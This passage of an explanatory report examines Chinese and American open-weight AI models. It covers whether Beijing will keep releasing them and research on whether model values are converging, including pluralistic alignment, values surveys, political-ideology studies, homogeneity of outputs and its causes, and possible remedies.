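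Some buyers do care about a model's origin. Gorlla, CTGT's chief executive, told Semafor that companies in regulated industries are "stuck in paralysis", partly because they fear that inherited censorship could distort a model's account of topics such as risk in Chinese property. Nathan Lambert, quoted by Willison (2025), said that for companies that rule out DeepSeek and Qwen, the best open models left in 2025 were Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, whose licences were restrictive enough to put off an IT department too.

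### Beijing's own hesitation

China's government could end open release at any time. The House committees say that the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Some Chinese developers have themselves begun to tighten their licence terms, requiring certain large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

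In July 2026 Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries must encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's next point was about security and control, and concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these with openness. Many observers had taken Xi's statement as a firm commitment. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investors and perhaps cloud customers, and they let other people supply the chips, which China lacks.

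Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy. The weights already contain some political discipline, the strongest models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone using one to reach a large Chinese audience would have to go through platforms that check identities and monitor users. The first two reasons are weaker for small models. Interpretic's version of Qwen, with 27 billion parameters, is small enough to run on a good workstation, and its political discipline is mostly gone. The third reason still holds, since a person running such a model at home can't easily publish what it writes.

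Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason for Beijing to stop releasing open-weight models, because anyone can use a capable one to attack Chinese networks as easily as American ones. If Beijing did stop, the models already abroad would stay in use with their current political training, and foreign developers would have to maintain and correct them without new versions from China.

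## Whether open-weight models are growing more alike in their values

Models from different countries give similar answers about everyday morality and rather different ones about politics. Researchers have measured the similarity in several ways, but there is little evidence that it is increasing across the field. Its cause is also hard to identify, because developers use much of the same web text and many of the same training methods, and some train on outputs from the same models.

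### Variety between models and within one

Pluralism, in AI research, means representing the range of values that people hold. A set of models can be pluralistic because its members differ, and a single model can be pluralistic because it can present several views. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a single model to do this:

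- An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers.
- A steerable model faithfully takes on a particular perspective when asked.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Suppose 60 per cent of a country's people think adult children should put their parents' care before their careers, and 40 per cent disagree. All nine models in use around the world favour the career. The country then builds a tenth that always favours the parents. This adds variety worldwide, because the chance that two different models picked at random disagree rises from zero to 20 per cent (9 of the 45 possible pairs). But it removes variety within the country if everyone there switches to the new model, because two answers from the model never disagree, while two citizens picked at random disagree 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

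An Overton-pluralistic model would explain both views to every user, and a steerable one would argue for whichever view the user wanted. A distributionally pluralistic model would side with the parents in 60 conversations out of 100. This is useful for simulating a survey but odd for advising someone about their mother, because the advice would depend on chance.

All three approaches to pluralism have limits. A model that presents every view can give a weak position more credit than it deserves, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable or which perspectives users may request. To match a population's opinions, a developer must first choose the population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask whose opinions a chatbot with users everywhere should match. A developer who calls a model pluralistic should therefore state how it handles disagreement and whose judgements it is meant to reflect,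 as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends.

### Everyday morality

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* is the most direct comparison of Chinese and American models on general values. Its researchers, mostly based in Hong Kong, gave ten models from each country two questionnaires. One has 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. The other, from the World Values Survey, asks whether 19 actions, including divorce and euthanasia, can be justified. They asked each model every question 20 times and compared the models' average answers with those of about 1,000 people for the first questionnaire and 5,000 for the second, roughly half from each country.

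To compare a model with a person, they rescaled each set of ratings to an average of zero and calculated

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u is the model's list of ratings and v the person's. The result is 1 if both rate the items in the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, similarity to Americans exceeded similarity to Chinese people by about 0.30, and the gap was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China. On the moral statements, a model's origin made no detectable difference. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, made its answers only slightly more like those of Chinese people.

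A few subjects account for much of the gap. The models and the Americans rated statements about care (avoiding harm to others) highest, while the Chinese participants gave them average ratings. The models were also more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese participants, and less accepting of corporal punishment. But the tilt toward the Americans isn't uniform, since it grew when the statements about authority and loyalty were left out.

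The Chinese participants' average answers to the moral statements were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people. The models leaned much more strongly toward American answers, but a national average is evidently a poor description of what people in China believe.

Other tests mostly gave similar results. Value Compass, a project that evaluates models' values, found that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-max were not notably closer to Chinese culture than other models. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that two DeepSeek models stayed close to American survey answers even when told to answer as Chinese people would, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could be steered acceptably towards either country's answers.

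*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found differences between Qwen and DeepSeek when it inferred their values from their reactions to debate statements. Qwen came close to Chinese culture on every dimension measured, whereas DeepSeek's acceptance of hierarchy was low, as in the United States. The method may have affected these results, because a model can pick a cautious number on a questionnaire and still take a different position when responding to a debate statement.

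### A narrow range, with exceptions

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They put 150,000 queries to each model and scored the answers on ten basic values, such as tradition, security and self-direction. The two most different national groups were 0.484 apart on their measure of distance, and most models were further than that from even the closest country. Models also varied less in their answers than people do, and 11 of the 21 representative models they list varied less than the population of any country. Open-weight models scattered somewhat more than closed ones.

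Zhang and colleagues conclude that models cluster around one idealised set of values. Their data are stronger evidence that models differ from people than that models resemble each other, since two models can be far from every country in different directions. In their table, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a distance of 1.505 and ByteDance's Doubao 0.536. If both figures use the same starting point and scale as the distances between countries, the two models are at least 0.97 apart, twice the largest national difference.

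The Economist found a similar tilt and more exceptions when it asked 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey in mid-2026. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes the results at length. Most models were secular and valued personal freedom highly, but Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was much more sympathetic to religion. On questions from an American voter survey, DeepSeek V3.2 was the only socially conservative model.

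The investor Tunguz (2026) notes that in the same test, DeepSeek's R1 was almost identical to GPT-4o, while the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash was very different from R1. If R1 learned its outlook from an American model, not every later DeepSeek model kept it. A developer's country, or even the developer itself, only weakly indicates a model's general values.

### Politics and hard choices

Differences are larger when the subject is political. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages, with prompts that did not mention opinions. They then gave each model its own description in a new conversation and asked it to judge how favourable the writer was towards the person. They used this method instead of questionnaires because models answer questionnaires inconsistently.

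The study labelled each figure with tags from a set of 61, such as support for the European Union or for nationalisation, and compared average ratings. Western models gave relatively high ratings to people associated with minority rights, equality and peace. Russian models rated people friendly to Russia more highly, and Chinese models rated critics of China especially low. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. Because that last comparison changes both language and origin, the difference can't be attributed to origin alone.

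Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini rated progressive figures more favourably than Grok did. Alibaba's Qwen gave higher ratings to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model gave higher ratings to those associated with central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was aiming at the Chinese market and Alibaba at international users.

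These findings are compatible with the surveys of everyday morality. China's mandate gives developers a reason to change answers about Hong Kong politicians, but not about divorce.

Models can also diverge outside politics when they have to choose between values. Anthropic gave twelve leading models scenarios that required such a choice and found many cases where they behaved differently. Two models may both rate honesty and kindness highly on a questionnaire, but answer differently when asked what to tell a dying patient. Questionnaires that cover one value at a time probably make models look more alike than they are.

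### Similar answers to open questions

Related research measures whether models produce the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and used another model to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.82 with a version of Qwen.

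*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objected that answers to the same request resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas had similarity scores above 0.8, the threshold for calling answers alike. But pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remained after correcting for this. Neither study had comparable answers from people.

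Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided the scoring problem by asking 105 models 96 questions with one-word answers, eight times each. When told to "Name a tree", the models answered oak 95 per cent of the time, although only 31 per cent of people in an older American study named it first. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories he could compare. The main exception was naming a country. Two thirds of the American students in the human sample named their own, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

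Parikh scored each model by the average of −log₂ q, where q is the share of the other models' answers that match its own. A higher score means more unusual answers, and each extra point means answers half as common. American models from the leading companies averaged 1.54 and Chinese ones 1.59, so the two groups' answers were about equally unusual.

In his data, newer versions of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen gave more conventional answers than older ones, but several recent Claude models gave less conventional answers, and DeepSeek's shifted in both directions. When he compared models of similar size, he found no clear trend across the major developers. Answers such as choosing oak aren't moral positions, though, and nobody seems to have tracked models' values by asking the same questions over several years. There is good evidence that the models' values are alike, at least on everyday morality,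 but not that they are growing more alike.

### Where the likeness comes from

Web text clearly affects models' values. The Economist included Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, whose answers rated God as extremely important and expressed strong pride in being British. Modern models learn from a web that is about half English, and Value Compass reports that developers translate much of their non-English training data from English. A Chinese company can therefore train on a lot of Chinese text that was translated from American text.

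Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested whether fine-tuning makes models alike or only brings out a similarity that already exists. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the subjects they later tested. The model still favoured particular metaphors for most subjects, so it must have learned those preferences earlier. They then added one example calling time a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model never used the sandwich and chose a river in 48 per cent of its answers. It took five to seven copies of the odd metaphor to change that, while a single example was enough to strengthen a common one.

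If values behave in the same way, a teacher model needs very few examples to reinforce the web's usual outlook, but more to teach unusual values. The effect of American teachers would then be hard to see, because it would look like a stronger version of the values the base model already had.

Training methods also contribute. In Parikh's tests of models with published intermediate versions, fine-tuning moved the models towards the common answers more than any other stage, though the base models already ranked the most common answer first in more than half of the categories. Developers in both countries also train models to be harmless. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* suggests this as a reason the models all rate care so highly. A developer could give a model that value by using the same training method, without any foreign text.

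The case for shared teachers is weaker. The transfer experiments show that a teacher can pass on values, and DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are close to GPT-4o, as one would expect if it had passed its values on to them. But competing American companies produce equally conventional models, so distillation isn't needed to explain the general pattern. DeepSeek V3.2 adds to the doubt. It comes from the same original base as the version of V3 that Parikh tested, but later training made its answers far more unusual, scoring 3.23 against 1.61.

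These causes are hard to separate because some of the web text came from ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues name shared data and synthetic data as possible explanations and leave the question open. On present evidence, web text and common training methods probably explain most of the similarity, and shared teachers add to it in some models.

### Do mandates protect a country's values?

Supporters of a mandate can argue that it protects a country from imported values, and Buyl and colleagues' results on Hong Kong politicians suggest that it does so for the subjects it lists. It has done very little on other subjects. Developers released most of the Chinese models in the surveys while China's mandate was in force, and those models still answered moral questions more like Americans.

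Critics say that a mandate replaces a people's values with those of its government. Officials and companies wrote China's list of 31 risks, and the standard doesn't require them to consult public opinion. The gap between the required answers and public opinion is hard to measure because the World Values Survey has no Chinese responses to some of its questions on security and political regimes. Even if most people agreed with the official position, a model that gave only that position would leave out everyone else's views, like the model in the example that always sides with the parents.

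The criticism applies more to politics than to private life. On divorce or corporal punishment, Chinese models mostly express neither the government's views nor those of the average Chinese respondent. So a mandate can fail in both ways at once, by suppressing some domestic political opinions while letting in foreign habits on other subjects.

### Do open weights keep variety safe?

Models already express similar values on many subjects, and some people worry that training on outputs from the same teacher models will make them all alike. Grok's softness on religion and the differences between DeepSeek's own models show that a developer can move away from these shared values. This could become harder if outputs from a few teacher models fill the most popular fine-tuning datasets with the same outlook. Counting models can overstate their variety, since Qwen's many derivatives all started from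 values that Alibaba's training left in the weights.

An optimist could argue that open-weight models will stay varied because anyone can retrain them. Retraining does work on subjects that people choose to change, as the modified Chinese models show. Changing a model's values can also take little effort. Zhang and colleagues found that a prompt is enough to shift some values, and that others require changes to the weights, which they could make without harming the model's general abilities.

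But people have to know what to change, and few customers will notice that a model's answers slightly favour careers over parents. Most users also use a model without modifying it. Community-made models in Parikh's test gave more unusual answers, averaging 2.50 against 1.54 for the leading American companies' models. When he made models always give their most probable answer, much of that difference disappeared, and one community-made model, WizardLM-2, became the most conventional of the 105. Its makers had widened the range of its answers without changing which ones were most probable.

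Open weights let people retrain a model to hold different values, which closed models mostly don't allow. Whether models' values become more varied depends on who has the money, the data and a reason to retrain them, and a large company can more easily afford retraining than a small language community can.

### What could help

Developers could disclose the models whose outputs they train on. This would take little work if they keep the records that China's data standard already requires for fine-tuning data, but publishing those records might reveal trade secrets or amount to admitting a breach of an American company's terms. The disclosure would have to name the exact model, because naming only "Claude" would tell a buyer rather little. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Anthropic's study of more than 300,000 conversations found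 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was warmer and more deferential, while Claude Opus 4.7 more often questioned assumptions and gave unrequested warnings. Nobody seems to have tested whether disclosure changes what developers do, and it can't cover model-written text that enters training data through web pages.

A developer could also test a teacher before using it. The two questionnaires in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* require 1,100 short answers per model, or 6,600 to cover every combination of language and nationality, which is inexpensive for any company that can afford to distil. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* proposes a standard version that regulators could use to compare models with national samples, though its framework is not yet fully operational. These tests would measure the teacher's preferences but not how much of them will pass to the student,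 so the developer would still have to test the student, preferably with hard choices between values as well as questionnaires.

Using several teachers dilutes the influence of each, as in the imprinting study, but the developer must pay for or run more models and keep records for each. A mixture of teachers adds variety only where they disagree. If 80, 78 and 76 per cent of three teachers' answers favour personal choice, an equal mixture will favour it 78 per cent of the time, however divided the country's people are. Parikh found that even models that avoid the most common answer tend to give the same second answer. For example, mustard made up 91 per cent of the condiments other than ketchup. Jiang and colleagues warn for similar reasons that combining models may not produce real diversity. Developers should choose teachers for their measured differences, since models from different companies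 may still give similar answers.

Locally collected preference data addresses the problem most directly, because people in the country judge which answers are better. But at Lambert's prices, 10,000 human comparisons cost from $10,000 to over $100,000, while the same number from a model costs less than $100. A small country could afford the human comparisons, though perhaps not for each of its languages. Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training hardly changes a model's values unless the answers in each pair take opposite sides.

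OpenAI has tried a more informative way of collecting such data. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked a crowd about contested prompts and recorded both people's preferences and the criteria behind them. Scores based on those criteria predicted human rankings that had not been used to build the scores, and revealed differences between GPT-5 models. This shows that the data can capture what people care about, but the team did not test whether training on it gives a model a country's values. Teuken, a German-led model whose developers set out to reflect European values, is a more practical precedent. Buyl and colleagues found that it was distinct from the other models in French and Spanish, but did not establish which part of its training caused this.

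A model trained on local data can still leave out minority views. Sorensen and colleagues point out that ordinary preference training fits the average person and treats disagreement as noise, so a dataset in which 60 per cent favour the parents may produce a model that always favours them. Developers can instead keep the individual judgements and train the model to present both views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training even a single small model to do this. The developer then has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and under a mandate the state has already excluded some.
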